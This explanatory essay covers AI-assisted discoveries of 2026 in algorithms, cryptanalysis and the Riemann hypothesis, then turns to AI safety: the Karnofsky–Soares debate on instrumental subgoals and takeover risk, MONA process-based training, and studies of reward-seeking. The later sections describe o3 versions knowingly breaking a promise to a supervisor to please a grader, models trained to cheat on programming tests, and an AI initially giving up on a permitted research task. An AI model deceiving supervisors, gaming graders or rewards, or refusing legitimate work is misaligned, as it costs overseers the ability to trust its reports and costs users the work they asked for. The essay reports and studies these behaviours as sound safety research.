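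*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measures how readable a model's reasoning is by cutting off its solution to a mathematical word problem before the answer, hiding the problem, and asking a language model to predict the result. If the text says that a baker made 36 muffins in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, a good reader should predict 54. The readers include the model that wrote the text as well as other models. If a model could finish its own reasoning but other models couldn't, it would probably have developed its own shorthand. Unfamiliar notation wouldn't by itself prove an unfamiliar method, since mathematicians' private notes can be just as hard for an outsider to follow.

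## The AI discoveries of 2026 and how they were reached

R1-Zero trained on problems with known answers. In 2026, language models also solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades without success, and in a few cases the people involved described how the work was done. These accounts cover the results, some of the steps and occasionally the models' written reasoning, but not their internal computation.

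### The cheapest way to connect a network

Suppose a company wants to link four towns by cable. A–B costs 1, B–C costs 2, A–C costs 3, C–D costs 4 and B–D costs 5. The cheapest network that reaches every town, called a minimum spanning tree, is A–B, B–C and C–D, for a total of 7. A simple way to find one is to sort the links from cheapest to most expensive and accept each in turn unless it closes a loop, as A–C would here. Sorting is the slow part, because doubling the number of links slightly more than doubles the time it takes. Any method has to look at every link, so the ideal running time is proportional to the number of links, which is called linear time.

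In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan reached linear time on average with an algorithm that makes random choices. Bernard Chazelle came close without random choices, missing linear time by a factor that grows so slowly that it hardly matters in practice. Pettie and Ramachandran (1999), in *An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm*, described an algorithm that finds the best order of comparisons for tiny networks by exhaustive search and reduces large networks to tiny ones. They proved that no other deterministic algorithm could beat it by more than a constant factor, but they couldn't say how fast it was.

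On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. If their algorithm uses edge weights only in comparisons, as Pettie and Ramachandran's 1999 algorithm does, then the 1999 algorithm must also have been linear. The new result would then add more to what is known about the problem than to the speed of solving it.

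In the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers as writing that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra had produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they themselves had verified, simplified and clarified them. The three specialists evidently understood the argument well enough to improve it, but they might not have thought of it themselves. Recognising a sound idea is easier than having one, and experts had been looking for such an algorithm since at least the 1990s. The researchers' statement also leaves open how many ideas the model tried and discarded.

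*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which addresses a neighbouring problem, acknowledges help from two Astra models with some of its proofs. It also draws heavily on human research, citing long-established work on spanning trees, minimum cuts and selection. At least in this area of computer science, the models seem to be extending earlier human work.

### The attack on HAWK

The fullest record of a discovery in progress comes from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The discovery concerned HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme (a way to check who sent a message) designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's designers included researchers there and at a Dutch national research institute. HAWK had survived two years of expert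 review as a candidate for a US standard.

HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. An ordinary square grid lands on itself after a quarter turn, and mathematicians call such a symmetry an automorphism. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of automorphism in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they had left open whether this was possible. Claude Mythos Preview found such an automorphism. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack.

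Several copies of the model worked together with access to published papers and mathematical software. They reviewed the literature, reasoned about the problem, ran computational experiments and then built a complete test of the attack. Two of them investigated the key idea. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and they agreed after exchanging messages. The human operator knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on keeping track of ideas and choosing software.

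The observable steps here are very close to what people do. A specialist who read the earlier proof would have seen the same open question. The exchange between the two agents also resembles the laboratory meetings Dunbar studied, where colleagues often rejected or replaced a researcher's conclusion. The process was unusually fast, taking about 60 hours, and the computing cost roughly $100,000.

Anthropic's other result looks less like human work. It concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, which scrambles a message in ten rounds. Researchers often study versions with fewer rounds. The best attacks on seven rounds build a huge table of intermediate values and look for matches. One stage used to require trying 256 possibilities. Claude devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but further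 improvements made the attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

At first Claude wouldn't try, writing that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on the problem and need a good amount of prompting, and later that the aim was something worth publishing. Over the following days Claude proposed and rejected several ideas before arriving at the fingerprint, which it then checked both mathematically and by experiment. This procedure resembles ordinary human research, but Claude didn't choose it entirely on its own, because the scaffold had told it to pose hypotheses and test them. Claude also wrote far more than any person could. It produced a billion tokens in all, which would take more than five years to read day and night at 250 words a minute.

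### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that what is now called the zeta function equals zero only at points on a single line, apart from some well-understood cases. If he was right, the number of primes below x can't differ from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of x. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

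In his announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument about a related problem. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions to certain equations in clock arithmetic by building a function with a zero repeated many times at every solution. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated ten times at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

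Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing repeatedly, but the proof gets a similar effect from a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over primes up to x, Claude suggested a chain about √x steps long. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

A later written version shows why the length matters. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compares an upper and a lower bound on the same quantity, a kind of volume. Let R measure how far a weighted sum over primes exceeds its expected value, and let m be the number of steps in the chain. For x = 1,000,000, m is 1,024. If two nearly equal dimensions in the proof are treated as equal, the comparison says that

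A − 3L ≤ A − mR + L + 2I,

where A is a shared constant and L and I are error terms. A cancels, which leaves mR ≤ 4L + 2I. Every extra step in the chain therefore tightens the limit on R, just as every extra repeat tightens Stepanov's limit on the number of solutions. With about √x steps, the limit is strong enough to prove the hypothesis, because a zero off the line would push the sum above it for some arbitrarily large x.

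The mathematician Alpöge chose the analogy behind the announced proof. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the corresponding situation for the whole numbers. Claude chose one step and "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end. The announcement's timeline begins with a related result from OpenAI on 6 October and ends on 16 November. The tools were mostly established parts of number theory. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* lists theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory.

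The proof stands out for how many tools it combines. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs, two AI-assisted and three by people, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had the widest spread, equivalent to an even division among 12 fields, and the highest share of links between steps that crossed from one field to another, at 29%. The analysis was automatic, though, and Zador, who isn't a mathematician, warns readers to treat it with care. A long first draft may also use fields that a shorter proof could avoid, and Alpöge expects the proof to be drastically simplified.

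Zador likens Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of moves. The map shows the finished proof and none of the abandoned attempts, so it can't support that comparison. Alpöge describes something closer to reasoning by analogy, by a model that knew far more of the relevant theory than any one person. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests a comparison with "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that expert players at first found baffling. The chain of √x lifts is the best candidate for such a move, though Alpöge said of it "what else could it be?" and mathematicians could see its purpose as soon as they heard it.

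In March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that the hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. On present evidence, he was roughly right about the new connection.

### Whether specialists can follow the proof

When the original proof passed its checks, nobody had read it all the way through. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". A day of computing had established that the proof was correct, which used to be the hard part, but the explanation that normally comes with a proof was missing.

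People began to supply it within days. A mathematician named Sernau found a shorter arrangement of the argument, and Rubinstein wrote an exposition. Liu's version is about 700 pages long and relies on the existing literature instead of the Lean code. On 29 November, Liu and the company Axiom Math separately posted proofs of a broader form of the hypothesis. Both proofs used the same strategy but carried it out in substantially different ways, which would be hard to do without some understanding of it. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one necessary estimate unproved.

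These papers are good evidence that the method can be learned, but weaker evidence that people have learned it. Liu thanks models from OpenAI and Anthropic for help with reasoning, checking and drafting, and Axiom Math's work relies on AI agents. Seven hundred pages is also far more than most number theorists will read closely. But length alone doesn't make a proof inhuman. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had been preparing a separate attempt of about 900 pages, and readers soon reported problems in it.

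An earlier result went through the same process faster, with other researchers evidently learning to use its idea in about two months. In August 2026 Claude raised the proven share of zeros on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said the result was an unintended by-product of asking for a proof of the full hypothesis, and that it extended earlier mathematicians' ideas. According to the references of *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026), Lamzouri had a new proof of a two-thirds bound by September, and Knausgård had reached 67.35% by October.

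### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. Mathematicians value a hard problem largely because trying to solve it produces new ideas, so a solution is only a proxy for understanding. A system that optimises for the solution can reach it without producing those ideas, much as a student can raise a test score without learning the subject.

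Tao, who signed the statement, had already proposed a remedy in a lecture that summer. In the passage McBurnett quotes, he called for less emphasis on being first to prove a result and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining the result, refereeing it and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". Sernau, Rubinstein, Liu and Holtz did this kind of work, which partly answers the medallists because the machine's proof gave people material to work on.

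A second answer is that a proof can be useful before anyone understands it. Mathematicians have derived hundreds of results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results are now theorems. The gain is limited, since almost every expert already believed the hypothesis. This answer is much stronger in cryptography, because people deciding whether to adopt HAWK needed to know whether it was weak, regardless of how the weakness was found.

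Zador goes further, arguing that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads, and that a larger theory may work just as well without giving them that feeling. This view applies better to prediction than to mathematics. A short idea can be used on other problems, as Stepanov's was, so compression is useful whether or not it gives a feeling of understanding. The medallists are right that a checked proof may lack such an idea. The papers of late November suggest that the Riemann proof contains one, though it took further work to make it explicit.

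### Cheap and costly checking

Answers to physics calculations are also easy to compare. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. It got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Graders had marked several of these wrong before the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. These corrections rule out mere copying of the expected answers, and people could make them only because they could redo the calculations. The score doesn't show whether Astra's derivations resembled a physicist's.

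Even within mathematics and cryptography, the effort of checking varies enormously:

| Result | How people checked it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | Ran the attack from start to finish | Part of the 60 hours |
| Attack on 13 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices | Chose a random key and let the attack recover it | A few hours |
| Attack on 7 rounds of AES | Worked through the argument | Nearly a month for two researchers |
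| Riemann hypothesis | Ran several independent proof checkers | About a day |

The AES attack would need 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, so nobody can run it to check that it works. Anthropic's researchers, who weren't cryptographers, had to learn enough about the subject to judge the argument, which Claude had developed in about a week.

Automatic checks also leave some questions to people. Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the conclusion is the intended one. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), reviewers therefore compared Alpöge's final statement with a vetted one in Lean's mathematical library. Lean also can't verify that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports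 that the mathematician who maintains a database of these problems called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found existing papers that he hadn't known about.

Laboratory science has no automatic checker like Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a molecular-biology result from a system of 950 agents. That many agents can read a vast literature and criticise one another's explanations, but they can't make cells grow faster, and their agreement can't replace an experiment. Testing errors also matter more when there are more ideas to test. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 biological mechanisms, of which ten are real, and each is tested by an experiment that gives the correct result 95% of the time. The experiments will confirm nine or ten of the real mechanisms and about 50 false ones, so only about one in six confirmed mechanisms is real.

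A model that generates a huge number of ideas, most of them bad, can therefore do excellent mathematics. Generating so many bad ideas would be a serious fault in a laboratory, where choosing well which ideas to test saves months. It would be worse in agents that ignore contrary evidence, as Ríos-García's agents often did.

### Harry Collins and tacit knowledge

The AI successes of 2026 came in the areas where Harry Collins would expect them. In the early 1970s, he studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Detailed descriptions had been published, but no laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one. Some of what those people knew was tacit, and they didn't always realise that it mattered.

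Collins also argued that experiments can't settle disputes by themselves. If a detector finds no signal, either there is no signal or the detector is faulty. Scientists can't tell which by checking whether the detector gives the right result, because they disagree about what the right result is. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. In practice, scientists escape it by talking to one another and judging whose work to trust.

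Applied to language models, the argument is that they learn from text, which leaves out tacit knowledge, and don't take part in the conversations through which a scientific community reaches its judgments. They should therefore make discoveries only in closed domains (Go is the standard example), where the rules are fixed and an answer can be judged without the community.

Spanning trees, the Riemann hypothesis, HAWK and the physics calculations all fit this description in that a procedure could establish whether each answer was right. They fit it less well in that Go has a fixed set of possible moves, while the rules of mathematics don't list the ideas that might prove a theorem. Mathematicians regard judging which idea is promising as a matter of experience and taste, which makes it a good example of tacit knowledge. Yet Claude chose the length of the chain, and GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the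 main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm. Either more of this judgment is recorded in text than Collins allows, or training on checkable problems can produce a substitute for it.

The human contributions to these discoveries support a defence of Collins fairly well for the Riemann hypothesis, but poorly for the cryptography. Alpöge chose the analogy that began the Riemann proof. In the cryptography work, Claude was ready to give up on AES, apparently because it had taken the literature's pessimism at face value, until a researcher insisted that there was something worth finding. But neither cryptography researcher had the specialist experience that is supposed to be indispensable, so this encouragement didn't supply tacit knowledge of ciphers.

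The argument is stronger for what happens after a discovery. A proof checker could certify the Riemann proof overnight, but mathematicians are still writing to one another and meeting to work out what it means. Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak about it.

The claim would be impossible to refute if its supporters called a domain closed whenever a model succeeded in it. Few people would have described the Riemann hypothesis as a closed problem in March, when Tao thought it might need a new type of mathematics. Collins's own case suggests a fairer test. Researchers could pick an instrument or a laboratory technique that newcomers usually fail to reproduce from published instructions, and give a model those instructions, the laboratory equipment and no contact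 with anyone who has done it before. The model would have to direct the work and find out for itself why the first attempts failed. If it succeeded about as quickly as a newcomer with an experienced colleague to help, the argument from tacit knowledge would be seriously weakened. None of the discoveries in mathematics or cryptography comes close to testing this.

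## Why the method matters for safety: the argument between Karnofsky and Soares

A mathematician can accept a proof that has passed a checker without knowing how the machine found it. AI safety researchers usually need to know more about the method, because they have to predict what a system will do in situations where it hasn't been tried. In late 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on the blog Cold Takes, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began a long exchange about what this means for AI that does research. Karnofsky set out both positions in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), and Soares reviewed the text.

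Karnofsky and Soares were mainly thinking of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Both wanted AI that could have new insights in this field and challenge its assumptions, but they disagreed about whether such an AI would already be dangerous.

Karnofsky and Soares did agree on what makes an AI dangerous. It has to be powerful enough to disempower humanity, pursue instrumental subgoals, and be unreliable at avoiding obviously harmful acts, such as making a bioweapon. Instrumental subgoals are aims that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

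Karnofsky and Soares also agreed that ambitious outcome-based training would probably produce such an AI. Rewarding results encourages instrumental subgoals because they help with nearly every difficult task. Overseers can punish only the harmful acts they notice, so the AI may learn to avoid harm only where they would catch it.

### Alice

The two then discussed a training scheme that Karnofsky had chosen because it seemed unusually safe. Developers start with a text predictor about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. By assumption, pretraining gives it the raw ability to do the work of a leading alignment researcher. The developers then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to direct it to one task, acting exactly as a particular researcher, Alice, would.

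Alice pursues some instrumental subgoals, as everyone does, but she doesn't do terrible things, so both men thought a completely faithful imitation of her would be safe. The difficulty is keeping the model acting like Alice when the research reaches questions that aren't in its training data.

Suppose Alice is working out what each unit in a neural network does. Early in training, the model learns shallow regularities about her, such as that her favourite colour is blue and that she examines units one at a time. These stop helping once Alice has decoded many units and must work out how they fit together or whether to redesign her whole procedure. A model that has learned only shallow regularities might decode the first unit again or write at length without making progress.

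According to Soares, a model that predicts Alice correctly at this point must have learned more general habits, such as building a broad understanding of the problem, removing obstacles, and reflecting on what one is trying to achieve and why. By reflection, Soares means developing new concepts and reconsidering one's aims, as a thoughtful person might. The AI doesn't need to rewrite its own code to do this. But someone who asks why a research plan matters may also conclude that they never really cared about its original purpose. Soares thinks it is hard to question a plan in this way without also questioning whether one cares about its purpose.

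The model also has to learn what Alice would never do, and Soares expects this to take much more training. Human text shows people pursuing instrumental subgoals in nearly every situation, but it seldom shows situations that severely test their restraint. Alice wouldn't murder a colleague to get more research money, but neither would someone who secretly wanted to conquer the world, because random murders are a bad strategy for that. The model could therefore predict what Alice does under almost any assumption about her ultimate goal.

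A model that pursues instrumental subgoals badly can detect that it isn't gaining knowledge or options, and adjust. But nothing similar prompts it to close a gap in its restraint, and using that gap may even help it reach its goals.

Soares concludes that the model will probably become useful and dangerous before its restraint is reliable. Its own reflection then takes it further and further from the situations where it learned that restraint. If it doesn't become dangerous, it probably never learned to do the research. Soares was about 85% confident in this argument.

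### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky considered the outcome possible but much less likely than Soares did. He argued that avoiding flagrantly awful acts requires far less of an AI than sharing all of humanity's values, and that a realistic amount of training might be enough to achieve it. His more important reply was that alignment research may need less reflection than Soares thought. An AI could do excellent research even if it were stupid in many ways and hardly ever reconsidered its goals.

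Neither man had much evidence. Soares's confidence came from playing an imaginary game. One player describes a way the trained AI goes wrong, and the other names a training example that would have corrected the fault. The first player then describes a subtler failure, or a shallower lesson the AI could have learned from the same example, and wins if the second has to rely on far-fetched training data. Soares acknowledged that the players invent everything and may disagree about who is being less realistic. Karnofsky relied on a different view of how creative work happens, and on conversations with machine-learning researchers who seemed to understand Soares's intuition and reject it. He thought someone who studied the question more closely might reasonably become 70% confident in Soares's view.

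Karnofsky and Soares also described specific evidence that might change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if an AI became the main contributor to an alignment paper about as impressive as the weaker items on a list of well-known alignment work. This would count only if the AI had been trained much as models were in early 2023 and still seemed silly in important ways. Karnofsky himself would reconsider if AIs were frequently lead authors on work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable in alignment research. Soares expected the evidence to be less clear, because he regards much of the alignment work that other people admire as hopeless.

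The discoveries of 2026 are some evidence against the general claim that new insight requires dangerous ambition. Models supplied the main ideas for a spanning-tree algorithm and much of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and showed no sign of turning against the people they worked with. But these problems had fixed goals and answers that a procedure could check, so the models had little reason to reconsider what they were trying to achieve.

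Modern training has also moved away from Karnofsky's gentle scheme. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems during its reinforcement learning, whereas Karnofsky had imagined about ten episodes.

### How closely the model imitates

That difference matters because, in Karnofsky's summary of Soares's view, the more coarsely a model imitates a person, the more its training resembles trial and error on results. The model could then produce human-like results through "very alien intermediate steps".

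Suppose Alice investigates why a network misclassifies certain pictures and concludes in her report that one faulty unit is the cause. A model that copies each of her steps will test the units and compare the results. A model rewarded only for producing the same report might find an old log that contains the answer, as some agents in ARIA's simulated worlds tried to do. It might also alter the network until the report becomes true. An overseer who reads only the report couldn't tell which method the model used.

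Even the most detailed imitation in the Alice scheme copies only text. Training rewards the model for predicting Alice's next words, which don't record everything that happens in her head. Claude learned from human text how to explain addition but computed 36 + 59 by a different method. A model could likewise write exactly what Alice would write in familiar situations, but for different reasons, and depart from her only in new situations. Karnofsky's scheme therefore protects less against alien methods than the word "imitation" suggests.

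### How central reflection is to research

Readers of *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* argued mostly about reflection. One described spending several weeks trying to prove that a mathematical object had a certain form, then realising that it didn't. The reader then asked why that form had seemed useful and whether something else would serve the same purpose. This kind of reflection can take researchers minutes for a failed calculation or years for a failed research programme.

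The habit could be dangerous in an AI whose goals are slightly wrong. Suppose developers ask it to design a system that always accepts correction, and it finds that their definition is impossible to satisfy. It then returns to its own goal in doing the task and looks for another way to achieve it. If that goal only roughly matches what the developers wanted, its new approach is likely to exploit the difference.

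The same commenter still put less weight on the argument than Soares did. As the commenter understood him, Soares thinks the slow part of research is letting go of a wrong idea, while the commenter thinks it is finding a good idea among an enormous number of possibilities. Another reader objected that top scientists don't generally go mad from self-examination, and that ordinary, incremental science seems a good default for an AI. A third thought language models had already shown that large collections of heuristics could do human-level intellectual work without long-term plans. Someone else replied that Soares would deny that such models were doing the relevant kind of research.

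The evidence from AI research since then fits the commenter's view that reconsideration happens at several levels. In the work on the AES cipher, Claude revised its own ideas, but a researcher set the aim and kept it from giving up. Models can evidently reconsider their methods while people decide on the goals. Soares would need to show that skill at reconsidering methods leads a model to reconsider its goals, and Karnofsky that the two stay separate even when an AI works for months without supervision.

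Soares's argument also implies that doing science as people do does not guarantee safety, because the dangerous habits are Alice's own. One reader suggested imagining an exact copy of a person that thinks a hundred times faster. Karnofsky believed that such a copy would be safe and that Soares would agree. Others weren't sure, since the copy could also reflect a hundred times as much, and people who reflect a lot sometimes reach disturbing conclusions. Another reader said that giving absolute power to certain top scientists would be disastrous.

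The two kinds of method therefore carry different risks. A model with alien methods may take harmful steps that its overseers don't recognise, while one with human-like methods may reconsider its purpose, as people do, but without the values that usually restrain people.

### Whether science is special

A remark by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a debate with Soares's longtime colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests a more hopeful view. Evolution hardly optimised human brains for science. Ngo inferred that it should be much easier to build an AI as good at science as Einstein than one equally good at taking over the world, which draws on abilities that evolution did favour. If so, there could be a period when AI scientists are extremely useful but not yet able to seize power.

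The same fact can support the opposite conclusion. If evolution didn't prepare people for science, they must do it with abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as planning, persuading and outwitting rivals. An AI that learned science by acquiring those general abilities would also have much of what it needed to pursue other goals.

Eleni Angelou came to a similar view after starting a project on AI models for science. In November 2022 Angelou expected that a model able to propose hypotheses, design experiments and evaluate the results would have to pursue goals and understand its own situation. Science seemed to need something that writing poems or planning holidays didn't. But Angelou couldn't explain why a robust ability to follow a recipe wouldn't make a model just as agent-like, and decided that science probably wasn't special. On this view, doing science and taking over the world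 require nearly the same abilities.

That comparison probably goes too far, because current models are much better at some intellectual tasks than at others. But it weakens one part of the case for treating AI scientists as uniquely dangerous. If the danger comes from general competence, it could arise just as easily in an AI that manages a company. Angelou also dropped the idea of keeping a science model safe by training it only on formal data, since today's language models have already been trained on much of the internet.

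### Training the steps

Process-based training responds most directly to the worry about alien steps. In Alice's case, the developers would reward each step based on whether a competent researcher thought it sensible, and wouldn't reward the model for the project's success. A step whose real purpose became clear only much later would then earn nothing extra when the plan succeeded.

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, while MONA uses an overseer's forecast instead. If rₜ is the reward at step t and aₜ is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, the credit for the action is

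- ordinary training: rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …, often with less weight on later rewards
- MONA: rₜ + aₜ.

In one of their experiments, a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns reward if the program passes. Ordinary training can teach the model to write easy tests, because they make the later reward easier to get. With MONA, the later reward doesn't affect how the model learns to write tests, and the overseer can mark easy tests down. MONA can prevent such a plan even if the overseer doesn't realise it exists.

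The main drawback is that the model can learn to make only the long-term investments that an overseer recognises as promising. An overseer would probably have approved some of the surprising steps of 2026, such as the long chain in the Riemann proof, whose purpose mathematicians saw at once. The AES attack would have been harder to approve, because people took much longer to check it than Claude took to devise it. A developer who waited for human judgment at every step would lose most of the speed that competitors who rewarded results would keep.

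How much accuracy a model loses when trained on human steps depends on the task. In Uesato's arithmetic experiment it lost none, but people already knew the correct steps for those problems. The experiment doesn't show how much progress developers would give up on problems people don't yet know how to solve, where Soares's argument applies.

Other objections are harder to answer with more money or time. MONA doesn't stop a model from deceiving its overseer within a single step. If the overseer judges written reasoning, the training shapes what the model writes, but its internal computation may still differ from that reasoning. Soares's worry also remains, because a researcher would approve of many of the instrumental steps that Alice takes. The person or program that judges the steps is another source of reward, so the model may learn to do whatever that judge rates highly.

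### Learning to please the grader

Two models can behave equally well for different reasons, just as two networks can add equally well by different methods. One may be honest because its developers want honesty, and the other because it expects the automated grader that scores its work to reward honesty. As long as the grader rewards honesty, nobody can tell the two models apart by watching what they do.

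Researchers call the second model reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means getting reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A game-playing program hacked its reward by driving a boat in circles, though it had no concept of a grader. A coding model is seeking reward without hacking it if it could fake its test results but decides not to because a grader would probably notice.

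In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader preferred one thing and another authority preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each authority wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so the models couldn't imitate an example.

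Most of the tests concerned harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The measure of reward-seeking is

Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R)).

R₁ is the share of programs in a given style when the grader prefers that style and the other authority opposes it, and R₂ is the share when the preferences are swapped. If R₁ is 80% and R₂ is 50%, then Δ is 1.39. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference more often than the other authority's.

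The tests include an opposing authority because of a result from early tests that described only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run for capability, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices in conflicts among those other three authorities changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but mixed on the other two.

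They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using the tool. In each condition, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference from the grader's. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
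|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds that the late version would break its promise were nearly 70 times as high when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished as when it held the other belief. For the early version, they were about twice as high. Before it saw any of the documents, the late version had broken the promise about as often as it did with the first belief, so that belief changed its behaviour little, while the other made it far more honest. In one run, the late version recalled that the leadership regarded broken commitments as failures, reasoned that the grader would run tests, and wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." It then made the promise and broke it. The team chose this example by hand, and its reasoning is unusually clear.

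The method also detected a difference in models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained with rewards that led them to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120B, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

These results are good evidence that outcome-based training can make a model give more weight to its grader. They don't show that it always does, because the o3 data come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the invented documents might also have changed the models in ways the team didn't check. The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so the results don't describe the product OpenAI released.

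The first attempt by an outsider to repeat the experiment, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* by the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026), compared the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, to become reward-seeking. The experiment may also have failed to give the model the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments to make the documents work, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

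### Why variety might make it worse

Developers usually respond to a model that has learned the wrong lesson by training it on more varied tasks. If a model has learned to recognise cows by the grass behind them, training it on pictures of cows on beaches will correct it. This may not work for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants earns high reward on every task.

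*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that varied training tasks can even encourage reward-seeking. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. If they all involve the same task, a habit that suits that task can earn reward 10,000 times. If they are split equally among 100 tasks, a habit that suits only one task can earn reward only 100 times. Reward-seeking, which involves working out what the grader will reward, can help in all 10,000 attempts. In the model, with enough variety, reward-seeking can outcompete the narrower habits even if it is very rare at the start.

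Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several AI companies and safety organisations, offers a way to measure such pressures. Its framework quantifies what makes a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. This fits what happened to o3, but a proper test would train copies of one model on narrower and broader sets of tasks and compare how strongly they side with the grader.

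Reinforcement learning can also reward good conduct directly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI study that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. After this training, GPT-OSS-20B improved in areas the training hadn't covered and was less affected by prompts designed to give it a bad character. The results were much weaker in other models, perhaps because the training examples were too poor or the models already behaved well. The GPT-OSS-20B result is encouraging, but a skilled reward-seeker would also do well on most tests of good behaviour. Applying Højmark's method before and after the training would show whether the model's reasons had improved too.

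### Whether safe motives have to be human-like

In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which takes the worry about alien minds much further. They argue that current training methods give AI systems a mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward. They think the world that best satisfied those drives would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI would be able to bring it about.

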